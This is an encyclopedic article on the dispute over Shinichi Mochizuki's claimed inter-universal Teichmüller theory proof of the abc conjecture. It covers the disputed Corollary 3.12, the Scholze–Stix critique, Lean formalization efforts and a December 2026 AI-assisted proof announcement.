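# The dispute over Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture

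## The abc conjecture and the proof announced in 2012

The abc conjecture in number theory concerns the prime factors of two whole numbers and of their sum. Joseph Oesterlé and David Masser proposed it in the mid-1980s. In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki, a mathematician at Kyoto University, posted four papers in which he claimed to prove it using inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), a framework he developed. In 2018, Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn and Jakob Stix of Goethe University Frankfurt concluded that one step of the argument has no proof. A journal nevertheless published the papers in 2021, and experts still disagree about that step.

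Whether the conjecture is true and whether Mochizuki's argument proves it are separate questions. The distinction has had practical importance since December 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a separate proof of abc, found with heavy use of the company's AI model Claude.

### The conjecture

The abc conjecture concerns three positive whole numbers a, b and c that have no prime factor in common and satisfy a + b = c. It compares c with the radical of the product abc, written rad(abc). The radical of a number is the product of the distinct primes that divide it, so the radical of 60,500 = 2²·5³·11² is 2·5·11 = 110.

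The radical of abc is usually larger than c. For 4 + 5 = 9, the product abc is 180 and its radical is 30. For 1 + 8 = 9, the product is 72 = 2³·3² and its radical is only 6, which is smaller than c because 8 and 9 are both perfect powers. Waldschmidt (2026), in *The abc of Number Theory*, points out that this is the only such case with c below 10. There are 120 such cases among the roughly 15 million triples with c below 10,000.

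The conjecture says how far the exceptions can go. For each ε above 0, only finitely many coprime triples satisfy

c > rad(abc)^(1+ε).

Put differently, for each ε there is a constant κ(ε) such that c < κ(ε)·rad(abc)^(1+ε) for every coprime triple. A convenient gauge is the ratio log c / log rad(abc), which is the power to which one must raise the radical to get c. For 1 + 8 = 9 it is about 1.23. The largest value on record belongs to a triple that Éric Reyssat found:

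2 + 3¹⁰·109 = 23⁵, that is, 2 + 6,436,341 = 6,436,343.

The only primes that divide the numbers in this triple are 2, 3, 23 and 109, so the radical is 15,042 and the ratio is about 1.63. A single triple like this doesn't contradict the conjecture, which allows finitely many triples with a ratio above 1.1, say, or above 1.001, but not infinitely many.

The conjecture would be false without the ε, as the family 1 + (3^(2^k) − 1) = 3^(2^k) shows. Its first two members are 1 + 8 = 9 and 1 + 80 = 81. The middle number is divisible by 2^(k+2), but the radical includes only one of those factors of 2, so c is more than 2^(k+1)/3 times the radical for every k. Therefore c exceeds the radical infinitely often. But the factor 2^(k+1)/3 grows only in proportion to log c, too slowly to keep the ratio of log c to the logarithm of the radical above any fixed number greater than 1.

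Mathematicians using ordinary methods could prove only much weaker results. The best unconditional bound in Waldschmidt's January 2026 survey, due to Cameron Stewart and Yu Kunrui, allows c to grow roughly like the exponential of the cube root of the radical, whereas under the conjecture c grows barely faster than the radical. Mathematicians could not even rule out a triple with a ratio of 2 or more.

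Number theorists care about the conjecture because it connects addition to multiplication. *Easy as ABC* (2022), a post on the blog Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP, explains it as meaning that numbers built from large powers of different primes cannot be related by addition. Many famous problems concern such relations. Suppose xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ, with no common factor, and assume a stronger abc conjecture in which c is always less than the square of the radical. The radical of xⁿyⁿzⁿ is at most xyz, which is less than z³. Hence zⁿ < z⁶, and n is at most 5. Exponents 3, 4 and 5 were settled long ago, so Fermat's Last Theorem would follow in a few lines, whereas Andrew Wiles's proof is long and difficult. The usual form of the conjecture, which has an unspecified constant, implies only that there are finitely many solutions for all exponents from 4 upwards taken together. It also implies the Fermat–Catalan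 conjecture, which states that xᵖ + y^q = zʳ has only finitely many coprime solutions when 1/p + 1/q + 1/r is below 1. Waldschmidt lists ten known solutions.

### From triples to elliptic curves

Mochizuki's papers approach abc through elliptic curves. Over the rational numbers, such a curve has an equation of the form y² = a cubic in x with three different roots. To a triple a + b = c one attaches the curve

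y² = x(x − a)(x + b).

Its roots are 0, a and −b, and the differences between them are a, b and c. If an odd prime p divides one of those numbers, two of the roots coincide modulo p and the curve has a singular point modulo p. Such a p is called a prime of bad reduction.

Two whole numbers summarise the bad primes. The discriminant Δ records them with multiplicity; for the curve above it is (abc)², apart from a power of 2. The conductor N records each of them once, and is rad(abc), again apart from a power of 2. Szpiro's conjecture, which Lucien Szpiro formulated before abc existed, bounds the first by the second: for each ε above 0 there is a constant C(ε) such that every elliptic curve over the rationals satisfies

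|Δ| < C(ε)·N^(6+ε).

For the curve of a triple, Szpiro's conjecture implies that (abc)² is at most about rad(abc)⁶. When a and b are both comparable in size to c, the left side is about c⁶, and taking sixth roots gives the abc bound. When a is tiny, the left side can be as small as about c⁴, and the inequality is too weak to give that bound. Oesterlé showed in 1988 that Szpiro's conjecture yields only a weak form of abc, in which the radical exceeds c^(5/6−ε) rather than c^(1−ε).

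One repair is to strengthen Szpiro's conjecture so that it also bounds the size of the curve's coefficients. Mochizuki instead uses a reduction that he worked out in an earlier paper and that Scholze and Stix summarise in *Why abc is still a conjecture*. It uses auxiliary coverings known as Belyi maps to show that it is enough to treat elliptic curves that are defined over number fields (finite extensions of the rationals) of bounded degree and whose behaviour at the prime 2 and in the real or complex sense stays within fixed limits. Those limits exclude the troublesome case in which a is tiny, and a bound of Szpiro's type suffices for the remaining curves. Neither side disputes this reduction.

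Participants in the dispute use a different notation for the discriminant, based on a number q that appears in nearly every argument about IUT. At a bad prime p of the kind that matters, the curve can be described over the p-adic numbers, a number system in which a number is small if a high power of p divides it. After at most a small extension of this system, the points of the curve correspond to the nonzero numbers, with two numbers counting as the same point if one is the other multiplied by a power of a fixed number q, called the local parameter of the curve at p. The exponent of p in q is the same as in the discriminant.

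Multiply each of these exponents by log p, add up over the bad primes, and the sum is the degree, deg(q). (Over a larger number field one uses prime ideals and their norms in place of primes, and divides by the degree of the field.) So deg(q) is in essence the logarithm of the discriminant, and Szpiro's conjecture becomes

(1/6)·deg(q) ≤ (1 + ε)·log N + a constant,

with a further term on the right for the discriminant of the number field when the field is not the rationals.

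For Reyssat's triple, leaving the prime 2 aside, q has exponent 20 at 3, 10 at 23 and 2 at 109. Its degree, deg(q), is 20·log 3 + 10·log 23 + 2·log 109, about 62.7, and a sixth of that is about 10.5. The logarithm of the conductor, which counts each prime once, is about 8.9. A sixth of the degree is larger, as one would expect of a record triple, and the constant in the inequality has to cover the difference. Proving abc this way means showing that the difference can never be much greater.

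### What Mochizuki posted, and who disputes it

Mochizuki works at Kyoto's Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences (RIMS) and had a high reputation long before 2012. Much of his earlier work is in anabelian geometry, which studies how much of a curve one can recover from an abstract group attached to it. Scholze and Stix call one of his theorems in this field "striking". The four IUT papers are subtitled *Construction of Hodge Theaters*, *Hodge-Arakelov-theoretic Evaluation*, *Canonical Splittings of the Log-theta-lattice* and *Log-volume Computations and Set-theoretic Foundations*. Mochizuki coined several of those terms, so a number theorist reading the papers in 2012 would have had to learn them from scratch.

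Quanta Magazine's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture* (2018) puts the four papers at more than 500 pages and the earlier work they refer to at about 500 more. In *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, a blog post written three months after the papers' release, O'Neil (2012) puts the background at thousands of pages, presumably because she includes all of Mochizuki's other papers. Many of those had not yet been peer reviewed. Project LANA (2026), a group of mathematicians who set out to examine the theory by computer, recall that many outside experts could not identify the key points of the argument or tell what they would have to check to be sure the whole proof was correct.

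By now everyone knows where to look. The disputed step is Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, an inequality that Mochizuki draws from the theorem just before it, Theorem 3.11:

−|log(q)| ≤ −|log(Θ)|.

The left side is deg(q) with a minus sign and a scaling factor. The right side measures an object that Mochizuki builds from certain powers of the same parameters q. The fourth paper derives the bound on deg(q) from this inequality, so if Corollary 3.12 is unproved, so are all the papers' conclusions about abc.

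Mochizuki says that the corollary follows from the theorem, and that his critics have merged objects the theory must keep distinct. The proof's defenders include Yuichiro Hoshi, Mochizuki's colleague at RIMS, and Ivan Fesenko, who helped organise a 2015 workshop on the theory at Oxford. Scholze and Stix say that the step fails and that small changes cannot fix it. Kirti Joshi is the best known of several mathematicians who have tried to rebuild the argument on other foundations. Since 2025, Project LANA, led by Fumiharu Kato, has been trying to state the step precisely enough for a computer to check. Hoshi is a core member, alongside mathematicians from outside Mochizuki's circle. The project had reached no verdict as of July 2026.

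### Proof assistants and "sorry"

Project LANA uses Lean, a proof assistant. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes Lean as a programming language for expressing mathematical arguments precisely enough for a computer to verify. A user writes definitions, a statement and a proof in a file, and Lean checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. A proof that passes establishes the statement in the file, but Lean cannot check whether the definitions mean what a reader supposes, so a person still has to read them.

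Authors often want to write down a statement before they have its proof, and Lean lets them put the keyword "sorry" in place of the missing argument. Lean accepts the file but attaches a notice that the declaration uses sorry, as seen beside the unproved theorems on the Lean website. Such a file shows that the statement is well formed but gives no evidence that it is true.

Alpöge's release of December 2026 is of this kind. Hunt (2026) reports in *Levent Alpöge* that it consists of 41 Lean files, including a version of abc over number fields, with `sorry` in place of the proofs. The proofs are to follow later, according to a Polish news story of 8 December, *Matematyk z Anthropic ogłosił, że rozwiązał kilka największych zagadek. Z pomocą Claude'a* (Spider's Web, 2026).

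The dispute has now run for more than fourteen years. Most of the dates below come from Project LANA's history of it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2012 | Mochizuki releases the four IUT papers and submits them to a journal. |
| October 2012 | Vesselin Dimitrov and Akshay Venkatesh point out an error in one of the papers. Mochizuki acknowledges it, says that the result stands, and begins to post corrected versions. |
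| 2015–2016 | Workshops on the theory take place at RIMS, in Beijing and at Oxford. |
| March 2018 | Scholze and Stix spend a week in Kyoto in discussion with Mochizuki and Hoshi. Their report that there is no proof appears online in September. |
| 2020 | *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences* (PRIMS), a journal that Mochizuki edits, accepts the papers. |
| 2021 | PRIMS publishes them as a special issue, volume 57, numbers 1 and 2. |
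| July 2023 | A Japanese businessman, Nobuo Kawakami, offers a million dollars for a peer-reviewed paper that shows an essential flaw in the theory. |
| February 2025 | Project LANA holds its first working session on the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. Later that year Mochizuki's own group begins separate work in Lean. |
| July 2026 | Project LANA releases an interim report and Lean code. It has not reconstructed a proof of the step, and gives no final judgment. |
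| December 2026 | Alpöge announces a separate, AI-assisted proof of abc and releases only the statements. |

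## Mochizuki's case: how the theory is meant to give the inequality

Mochizuki's strategy is to compare the local parameters q of an elliptic curve with a power of them, q^N, for some N greater than 1. The degree of q^N is exactly N·deg(q). Suppose one could show that the two degrees nevertheless nearly agree, in the sense that

N·deg(q) ≤ deg(q) + C

for a comparatively small number C. Then deg(q) would be at most C/(N − 1). A positive number can be close to N times itself only if it is small, and a bound of Szpiro's type follows if C depends on little more than the conductor and the number field. Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, describes his theory in these terms: multiplication by N leaves the height of the curve (in essence deg(q)/6) unaffected up to a mild error, so the height has a bound.

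### The subgroup that most curves lack

For a few special curves, a short classical argument gives the near-agreement. For a prime ℓ, the points P of the curve with ℓP = 0 form a group E[ℓ] with ℓ² elements. Near a bad prime, where points are numbers modulo powers of q, the elements of E[ℓ] come from the ℓ-th roots of unity and the ℓ-th roots of q. The roots of unity form a subgroup of order ℓ. A global multiplicative subspace is a single subgroup of order ℓ, defined over the number field, that coincides with the roots of unity at every bad prime.

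Given such a subgroup, divide the curve by it. Near a bad prime this amounts to raising every number to the ℓ-th power, which sends the roots of unity to 1 and q to q^ℓ. The new curve therefore has degree ℓ·deg(q). But dividing by a subgroup of order ℓ can raise another measure of size, the Faltings height, by at most ½·log ℓ. Apart from a real or complex contribution, the Faltings height is deg(q)/12. So

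ℓ·deg(q)/12 ≤ deg(q)/12 + ½·log ℓ,

and deg(q) is at most 6·log ℓ/(ℓ − 1), or about 1.9 for ℓ = 7, plus an allowance for the contribution left out. Mochizuki, Fesenko and colleagues (2022), in *Explicit Estimates in Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory*, work out a version of this argument with the allowance included. They obtain an absolute bound for suitable curves over the rationals and imaginary quadratic fields. That part of their paper uses only classical tools.

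Most curves have no such subgroup. The Galois group of the number field, which consists of the symmetries of the algebraic numbers that fix the field, permutes the points of E[ℓ]. A subgroup is defined over the field only if all these permutations map it to itself. For most curves and primes, the permutations include all of SL₂(F_ℓ), the 2 × 2 matrices modulo ℓ with determinant 1, and no subgroup of order ℓ is mapped to itself by every such matrix. Mochizuki treats only curves for which the permutations include SL₂(F_ℓ), so the classical argument never applies to them.

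Mochizuki uses a partial subspace instead. He adjoins the coordinates of all the points in E[ℓ] to the number field, which gives a larger field K. Several primes of K lie above each prime of the original field. A subgroup of order ℓ chosen over K agrees with the roots of unity at some of these primes but not at others. He selects one prime of K above each original prime so that the subgroup agrees with the roots of unity at the selected bad primes. When only the selected primes are considered, the curve seems to have a global multiplicative subspace.

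No standard operation can cut the selected primes out of K, because the selection and its complement are both infinite. In a passage of the first IUT paper that Project LANA quotes, Mochizuki says that doing so requires "dismantling" the prime structure of the number field. Much of IUT consists of methods for taking the arithmetic of a field apart and tracking what one can still compute from the pieces.

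### Sharing a computation across a weak link

Project LANA illustrates the method with two familiar rings, the whole numbers Z and the ring F₃[T] of polynomials in T with coefficients modulo 3. In both rings, every nonzero element is 1 or −1 times a product of primes, in only one way, where the primes of F₃[T] are the irreducible polynomials with leading coefficient 1. Both rings have an infinite list of primes, so pairing off the two lists gives a dictionary between the nonzero elements that respects multiplication. If 2 corresponds to T and 3 to T + 1, for example, then 4 corresponds to T² and 6 to T(T + 1).

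The dictionary does not preserve addition. In Z, 1 + 1 is the prime 2, which corresponds to T, but in F₃[T], 1 + 1 is −1. Writing "2" for both would soon lead to a contradiction, so LANA attaches the labels † and ‡ to everything on the two sides.

Still, the dictionary preserves some notions that involve addition. The ideal generated by 4 and 6 is the set of all numbers 4x + 6y, which are exactly the even numbers. On the other side, the polynomials T²x + T(T + 1)y are exactly the multiples of T. The dictionary matches the nonzero elements of these two sets because, in both rings, the ideal generated by two elements consists of the multiples of their greatest common divisor, and divisibility involves only multiplication. In LANA's terms, the two sides share the construction of ideals, since each ideal can be constructed using only the structure that the dictionary matches. IUT is supposed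 to do the same for the computation of degrees, up to a small error. As LANA warns, the toy model lacks counterparts of several important parts of the theory, so it explains what "sharing" means but gives no reason to believe that degrees can be shared.

Mochizuki's own simplified picture uses two copies of the same ring. He glues the nonzero elements of one copy to the N-th powers in the other by sending x to x^N. This too respects multiplication but not addition, since (1 + 1)^N is not 1^N + 1^N. On a logarithmic scale, it matches each size with N times that size, which is the comparison the strategy requires. If N is a prime p, the two additions do agree modulo p, since (x + y)^p = x^p + y^p modulo p. For the whole numbers in general, Mochizuki grants that describing one ring structure in terms of the other looks "hopelessly intractable". He instead aims to build a common container from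 the shared data, a single object in which one can locate both ring structures up to controlled ambiguities.

### Hodge theaters and the Θ-link

In IUT, two Hodge theaters, built from the same elliptic curve and prime ℓ, take the place of the two rings. Each theater contains two kinds of data. The "étale-like" data are groups of symmetries, such as Galois groups and the fundamental groups that describe the coverings of a curve. The "Frobenius-like" data are sets of numbers with their multiplication, on which those groups act.

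Mochizuki treats the groups as abstract groups and forgets what they originally permuted. LANA gives an elementary example of what this can lose. For the group of all permutations of five objects, the multiplication table alone is enough to identify the elements that swap two objects and leave the rest alone. For six objects it is not enough, because the table has a symmetry that exchanges these swaps with permutations made of three separate swaps.

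How much anabelian geometry can recover depends on the abstract group one starts from. Let v be one of the selected primes. From the Galois group G_v of the p-adic field at v, one can recover the prime p, the degree and ramification of the field, and the multiplicative group of its units (the numbers of p-adic size 1), but not the field's full ring structure. From a larger group Π_v, which also reflects the coverings of the curve, one can recover the field with both its addition and its multiplication and, at a bad prime, also the parameter q. Mochizuki calls this ring structure at v the arithmetic holomorphic structure.

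The Θ-link joins two theaters along two sorts of weak data. The first is the unit part, which consists, at each selected prime, of the group G_v acting on the units, with roots of unity treated as 1. The second is the value part, which in LANA's simplified version is a real line with one marked point, the pilot. The link matches the Θ-pilot on the left with the q-pilot on the right. It does not match the fields, the curves or the groups Π_v.

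Since the ring structures do not correspond, there is no preferred isomorphism between the left and right copies of G_v. Mochizuki therefore uses the set of all isomorphisms between them, called a "full poly-isomorphism", and requires later constructions to work for every one of them. Scholze and Stix dispute the need for this, and for keeping two labelled copies at all.

The q-pilot consists of a 2ℓ-th root of q at each bad prime, so its degree is deg(q)/(2ℓ). The Θ-pilot consists of the j²-th powers of the same roots, for j = 1, 2, …, (ℓ − 1)/2, and its degree is the average over j. The average of j² is ℓ(ℓ + 1)/12, which serves as N. For ℓ = 7, j runs over 1, 2 and 3, and the average is 14/3.

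Reyssat's triple has a deg(q) of about 62.7. For ℓ = 7, its q-pilot has degree 4.5 and its Θ-pilot has degree 20.9. By the definition of the Θ-link, the two pilots are versions of the same marked point.

### Where the squares come from

The powers q^(j²) come from a theta function. On a suitable covering of the curve near a bad prime, with coordinate U, this is the series

Θ(U) = Σ (−1)ⁿ·q^(n(n+1)/2)·U^(2n+1),

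where n runs over all whole numbers, positive and negative. Put U = i·q^(j/2), where i is a square root of −1. The signs cancel, and each term becomes i times q to the power (n² + n + 2nj + j)/2. With m = n + j, this exponent is (m² + m − j²)/2. The part that depends on m gives the same sum for every j, so

Θ(i·q^(j/2)) = q^(−j²/2)·Θ(i).

Dividing by Θ(i), inverting, and taking an ℓ-th root gives q^(j²/(2ℓ)), the j²-th power of the 2ℓ-th root of q, which is the value needed for the Θ-pilot.

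Mochizuki gets the powers of q from a theta function, rather than writing them down directly, because the function can be recovered from the group Π_v. Its values therefore need not be carried across the link as numbers in a field. The recovery uses Kummer theory, which encodes a number or a function by how Galois symmetries permute its n-th roots. Even Scholze and Stix call Mochizuki's algorithm for recovering the theta values "ingenious".

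The Kummer code is written in terms of roots of unity, because two n-th roots of a number differ by a root of unity. This is a weakness, since an abstract copy of all the roots of unity has many symmetries. Without a fixed correspondence between the abstract roots of unity and those inside Π_v, one would know q^(j²) only up to an unknown exponent, and LANA notes that getting an inequality like Corollary 3.12 would then be hopeless. The theta function fixes this correspondence because it has a zero of order exactly one at a certain point. Mochizuki calls this cyclotomic rigidity.

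### Log-links and log-shells

Turning the theta values into degrees also requires a region to measure them against, ordinarily the ring of integers O_v of the local field. O_v has volume 1, and multiplying it by p gives a region of volume 1/p, whose log-volume is −log p. But O_v depends on the ring structure, which the Θ-link does not preserve, so Mochizuki replaces O_v with a region he builds from the units.

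The p-adic logarithm turns multiplication of units into addition. Over the algebraic closure of a p-adic field, it matches the units, taken modulo roots of unity, with the entire field. So one can make a second copy of the field from the units of the first, using the old multiplication as the new addition. A log-link joins two theaters in this way. Mochizuki stacks infinitely many theaters in a vertical column, each joined to the next by a log-link. All the theaters in a column have the same étale-like data. The argument for Corollary 3.12 uses two such columns joined across the middle by a Θ-link, in a diagram shaped like an H.

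The log-shell at v is the region

(1/2p)·log(units of the field at v).

The log-shell contains O_v and can be built from the unit part of the data alone, so it is available on both sides of the Θ-link. For the p-adic numbers Q_p, the log-shell is exactly the ring of p-adic integers. In an extension where p ramifies (becomes a higher power of a prime), it can be larger than the ring of integers, by an amount that depends on the ramification. The discriminant of a number field also measures ramification, which is how the discriminant enters the final bound.

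### The multiradial algorithm and its three ambiguities

Theorem 3.11 describes an algorithm that takes the data the Θ-link matches and produces a collection of regions, which are the possible positions of the Θ-pilot. The regions lie in a container made from log-shells. For the label j, the container is a tensor product of j + 1 copies of the local data, a larger space in which one can formally multiply elements from different copies.

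Mochizuki first chooses a Hodge theater and identifies the unit part of the input with the corresponding part of the theater. This makes the group Π_v available, and from it he reconstructs the Kummer code of the ℓ-th root of the theta function. He then restricts the code to the subgroups of Π_v that belong to the points labelled j, which amounts to evaluating the function at those points. The results act on the log-shells by multiplication, just as numbers q^(j²/(2ℓ)) would, and the images of the log-shells are the regions. These steps do not determine a unique region, and Mochizuki accepts three indeterminacies.

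- Ind1 comes from the choice of an identification between the abstract group G_v in the input and the one in the theater. Every symmetry of G_v gives another choice.
- Ind2 comes from the same choice for the units, which have symmetries of their own.
- Ind3 comes from the log-links. If one follows a log-shell up the column and then passes to the étale-like data, the result differs from that of passing to those data directly. One can say only that all the results stay inside a common log-shell. This gives an upper limit on the size of a region and not its exact size.

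The ambiguities have to be large enough for the algorithm to make sense in both theaters and small enough for the resulting inequality to have content. Yamashita (2017), a supporter of the theory, describes the three ambiguities as "mild" in his survey of nearly 300 pages, *A Proof of abc Conjecture after Mochizuki*, and credits what he calls non-interference with keeping the output usable. Without it, elements of the number field or the theta values could get mixed up with the units that the log-links keep shifting. Elements of the number field don't, because an element that is integral at every place, including the real and complex ones, has to be a root of unity, and its logarithm is 0. For the theta values, Yamashita relies on a canonical way of splitting them off from the units.

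The regions need not be modules over a ring of integers, so they have no degree in the usual sense. Mochizuki takes the union of all the possible regions and then its holomorphic hull, which is the smallest module over the container's ring of integers that contains the union. A determinant converts the hull into an object with an ordinary degree. The hull's log-volume, averaged over the labels j, is the right side of Corollary 3.12, −|log(Θ)|.

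### Two computations of one number

According to Mochizuki, the corollary follows because the theory provides "two tautologically equivalent ways" of computing the log-volume of the q-pilot. One is to compute it directly in the ring structure of the right-hand theater, where the q-pilot lies. This gives −deg(q)/(2ℓ), which is −|log(q)|.

The other is indirect. Mochizuki keeps only the q-pilot data that the Θ-link matches. The same data also underlie the Θ-pilot in the left-hand theater, so he can run the multiradial algorithm there to obtain the regions. These lie in a container made from units, and the Θ-link identifies the left-hand units with the right-hand ones, so he can treat the regions as lying on the right. He then applies the logarithm once, which moves up one step in the right-hand column, and uses the ring structure there to form the hull. The hull and the original q-pilot therefore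 lie at different heights in the column, so Mochizuki repeats the construction at every height and treats the whole column as one object.

Mochizuki's claim is that the detour is a second computation of the same number, blurred by the indeterminacies. The true log-volume of the q-pilot must then be one of the values the detour allows. None of these is greater than the log-volume of the hull, and therefore

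−|log(q)| ≤ −|log(Θ)|.

If the claim is right, the inequality is informative because the two log-volumes start far apart. For Reyssat's curve with ℓ = 7, the Θ-pilot would have a log-volume of about −20.9 without any blurring, while the q-pilot has one of −4.5. The blurring has to make up the difference. The ramification of the field limits how much blurring there can be, so it also limits deg(q).

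Mochizuki bases the claim on three properties of the algorithm. The first, the input prime-strip link (IPL), is that isomorphisms arising in the course of the algorithm keep the output connected to the input data, the q-pilot on the right. The second, simultaneous holomorphic expressibility (SHE), is that both the output and its construction make sense in terms of the left-hand ring structure and also the right-hand one. The third, algorithmic parallel transport (APT), concerns how one gets from left to right. Mochizuki runs a single construction that is valid on both sides, much as one forms ideals by the same recipe in Z and in F₃[T], rather than moving a region on the left by a function.

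Much of the argument depends on these properties, which are stated largely in words. Project LANA points out that any two packages of the kind the Θ-link matches, built from the same curve and primes, are isomorphic. So if "linked" means only that an isomorphism exists, IPL holds trivially and proves nothing. Mochizuki must mean a stronger connection, and a proof has to specify it. LANA accepts his account of the plan, including that the final comparison takes place on one side of the Θ-link, but it has not been able to prove that the two computations agree.

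Mochizuki has since moved the hull and the determinant into an intermediate result, "Theorem 3.11.5", which does not appear in the published papers. APT and IPL are supposed to lead from Theorem 3.11 to this result, and SHE and IPL from there to Corollary 3.12. The last step then compares the q-pilot with the Θ-pilot relative to a single ring structure. He considers the logic of this part simple and thinks the interesting mathematics is in Theorem 3.11. Yamashita goes further and calls all the constructions in the four papers trivial for someone who has learned the preparatory papers, though he finds the way they fit together delicate. If they are right, it should be possible to write out the last step in full. Mochizuki's group is attempting this in Lean, and in April 2026 he described its code as still skeletal.

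### From the corollary to the bound

The passage from Corollary 3.12 to a bound on the curve is a short calculation. Scholze and Stix give an approximate version that leaves out several error terms. Write D for deg(q)/6. Write d for the logarithmic root discriminant of the number field, which is the logarithm of its discriminant divided by its degree. The left side of the corollary is

−|log(q)| = −deg(q)/(2ℓ) = −3D/ℓ.

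The right side is roughly the average, over j from 1 to (ℓ − 1)/2, of

j·d − j²·deg(q)/(2ℓ).

The second term is the size of the theta value with label j. The first is the allowance for the blurring. It grows with j because the container for j has j + 1 factors. The average of j is (ℓ + 1)/4 and the average of j² is ℓ(ℓ + 1)/12, so the right side comes to

−|log(Θ)| ≈ ((ℓ + 1)/4)·(d − D).

Substitute both expressions into the corollary, multiply by 4/(ℓ + 1) and collect the terms in D:

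D·(1 − 12/(ℓ(ℓ + 1))) ≤ d, approximately.

The fraction 12/(ℓ(ℓ + 1)) is the reciprocal of the average of the j². For ℓ = 7 it is 3/14, and D is at most (14/11)·d, or about 1.27·d. For ℓ = 101 it is 12/10,302, and D is at most about 1.0012·d. As ℓ grows the factor approaches 1, and this is where the coefficient 1 + ε in the abc conjecture comes from. The argument needs the squares, but Scholze and Stix argue that Mochizuki's reasoning supports only a version without the j², in which D cancels out.

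The approximate inequality is not literally true, because of the terms left out. Over the rationals d is 0, so it would imply that D is 0 or less, and no curve with a bad prime satisfies that. The term most obviously missing is the logarithm of the conductor, log N. As Scholze and Stix state it, the theorem in the fourth IUT paper reads

D ≤ (1 + α)·(d + log N) + β·ℓ,

with the conductor taken over the number field in question. Here α tends to 0 as ℓ grows and β stays bounded, for number fields of bounded degree.

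Reyssat's curve, with D about 10.5 and log N about 8.9, shows that the last term, β·ℓ, also matters. With 8.9 in place of d, the approximate inequality gives a bound of 11.4 at ℓ = 7, which the curve satisfies. At ℓ = 101 the bound is 8.94, which the curve violates, so β·ℓ has to make up the difference.

The choice of ℓ is therefore a compromise, because the coefficient is not close to 1 if ℓ is too small, and β·ℓ dominates the other terms if ℓ is too large. Mochizuki takes ℓ to be at least the square root of the curve's height, and larger than that by at most a logarithmic factor. For a curve of height 10,000, ℓ could be about 100, and an error of that order is 1 per cent of the height. For a curve of height 1,000,000, it is 0.1 per cent. The error becomes negligible relative to the height as the height grows, and the constant in the abc conjecture covers the curves of small height.

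Some error is unavoidable. According to *Mochizuki's proof of abc*, a page on the online mathematics wiki nLab, Masser found an infinite family of curves over the rationals for which log|Δ|/6 exceeds log N by at least √(log N)/log log N. An error term proportional to ℓ, and so roughly to the square root of the height, is only a little larger than these curves require. The approximate inequality also leaves out the contributions at the prime 2 and at the real and complex places, which the reduction by Belyi maps handles.

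### What supporters derive from the theory

Yamashita states the main consequence as a case of a conjecture of Paul Vojta. It concerns a curve that is "hyperbolic" after some points are removed, which for a line means that at least three points are missing. For every ε above 0, the height of a point whose coordinates lie in a number field of bounded degree is at most a constant plus 1 + ε times the sum of two terms. The first term is the logarithmic root discriminant of the field, and the second counts the primes modulo which the point coincides with a removed point.

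The abc conjecture is the case of the rational points on a line with 0, 1 and infinity removed. Each triple a + b = c corresponds to the point −a/b. Modulo a prime p, this point coincides with 0 if p divides a, with infinity if p divides b, and with 1 if p divides c. The primes to count are therefore those in the radical of abc, and the height of the point is the logarithm of c up to a constant.

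Mochizuki's four papers give no values for the constants. Mochizuki and colleagues (the others are Ivan Fesenko, Yuichiro Hoshi, Arata Minamide and Wojciech Porowski) set out to supply them. They first had to change the theory at the prime 2. Mochizuki had normalised the theta function using points of order 2 on the curve, which does not work at bad primes above 2. Porowski observed that points of order n have the required properties at every bad prime exactly when n = 6, and the paper rebuilds the relevant parts of IUT with this change. For coprime nonzero whole numbers with a + b + c = 0 (one of them is negative) and any ε from 0 to 1, excluding 0, they obtain

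|abc| ≤ 16·max{exp(1.7·10³⁰·ε^(−166/81)), rad(abc)^(3(1+ε))}.

They then apply estimates of this kind to Fermat's Last Theorem. If xᵖ + yᵖ = zᵖ, then |abc| is (xyz)ᵖ and the radical is at most xyz. With ε = 1 and p above 10, the second entry in the maximum is too small to bound (xyz)ᵖ, so (xyz)ᵖ is at most 16·exp(1.7·10³⁰). If p is large, x, y and z would therefore have to be small. Mochizuki and colleagues combine their theory with elementary estimates to conclude that no solution exists for prime exponents above 1.615·10¹⁴.

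For smaller exponents, the argument relies on other people's results. When p does not divide xyz, it uses a computation by Coppersmith. When p does divide xyz, an estimate by Preda Mihăilescu and Michael Rassias lowers the threshold to 257, and a classical result of Vandiver covers the primes below that.

The paper describes the outcome as an "unconditional new alternative proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the explicit inequality depends on Corollary 3.12, so the proof is unconditional only for a reader who accepts IUT. These results also do not independently test the disputed step. Wiles had already proved Fermat's Last Theorem by other means, so deriving it again does not show whether the step is sound. A numerical counterexample could in principle refute the new abc inequality, but it would need |abc| to exceed exp(1.7·10³⁰), a number with more than 7·10²⁹ digits, which no computer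 search could reach.

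## Scholze and Stix's case: why they say there is no proof

Scholze read the four papers soon after their release, when he was 24. Quanta Magazine reports that the two middle papers, with their long theorems and proofs of a few lines each, struck him as valid but insubstantial. The exception was Corollary 3.12. Partway through its nine-page proof, he could no longer follow the logic. He believed the proof was flawed, but for five years he mostly stayed out of the public discussion. He thought other readers would either find an idea he had missed or reach the same conclusion.

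In late 2017 a rumour spread that a journal had accepted the papers. Scholze then wrote, in a comment on the number theorist Frank Calegari's blog, that he could not follow the logic of the corollary's proof after Figure 3.8. Shigefumi Mori, a Fields medallist and colleague of Mochizuki's at Kyoto, offered to help arrange a meeting. Scholze asked Stix, an expert in anabelian geometry, to come with him.

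### The week in Kyoto

Scholze and Stix met Mochizuki and Hoshi at Kyoto University from 15 to 20 March 2018, with the Sunday off. The session times in Mochizuki's *Report on Discussions, Held During the Period March 15* (2019) add up to between 23 and 30 hours, excluding lunch breaks. Hoshi missed the second day. The four kept the meeting secret until it was over. Mochizuki likens it to a negotiation between two teams, in which he and Hoshi explained the theory and Scholze and Stix challenged the explanations. For most of the week, Mochizuki stood at the whiteboards while the others sat and asked questions.

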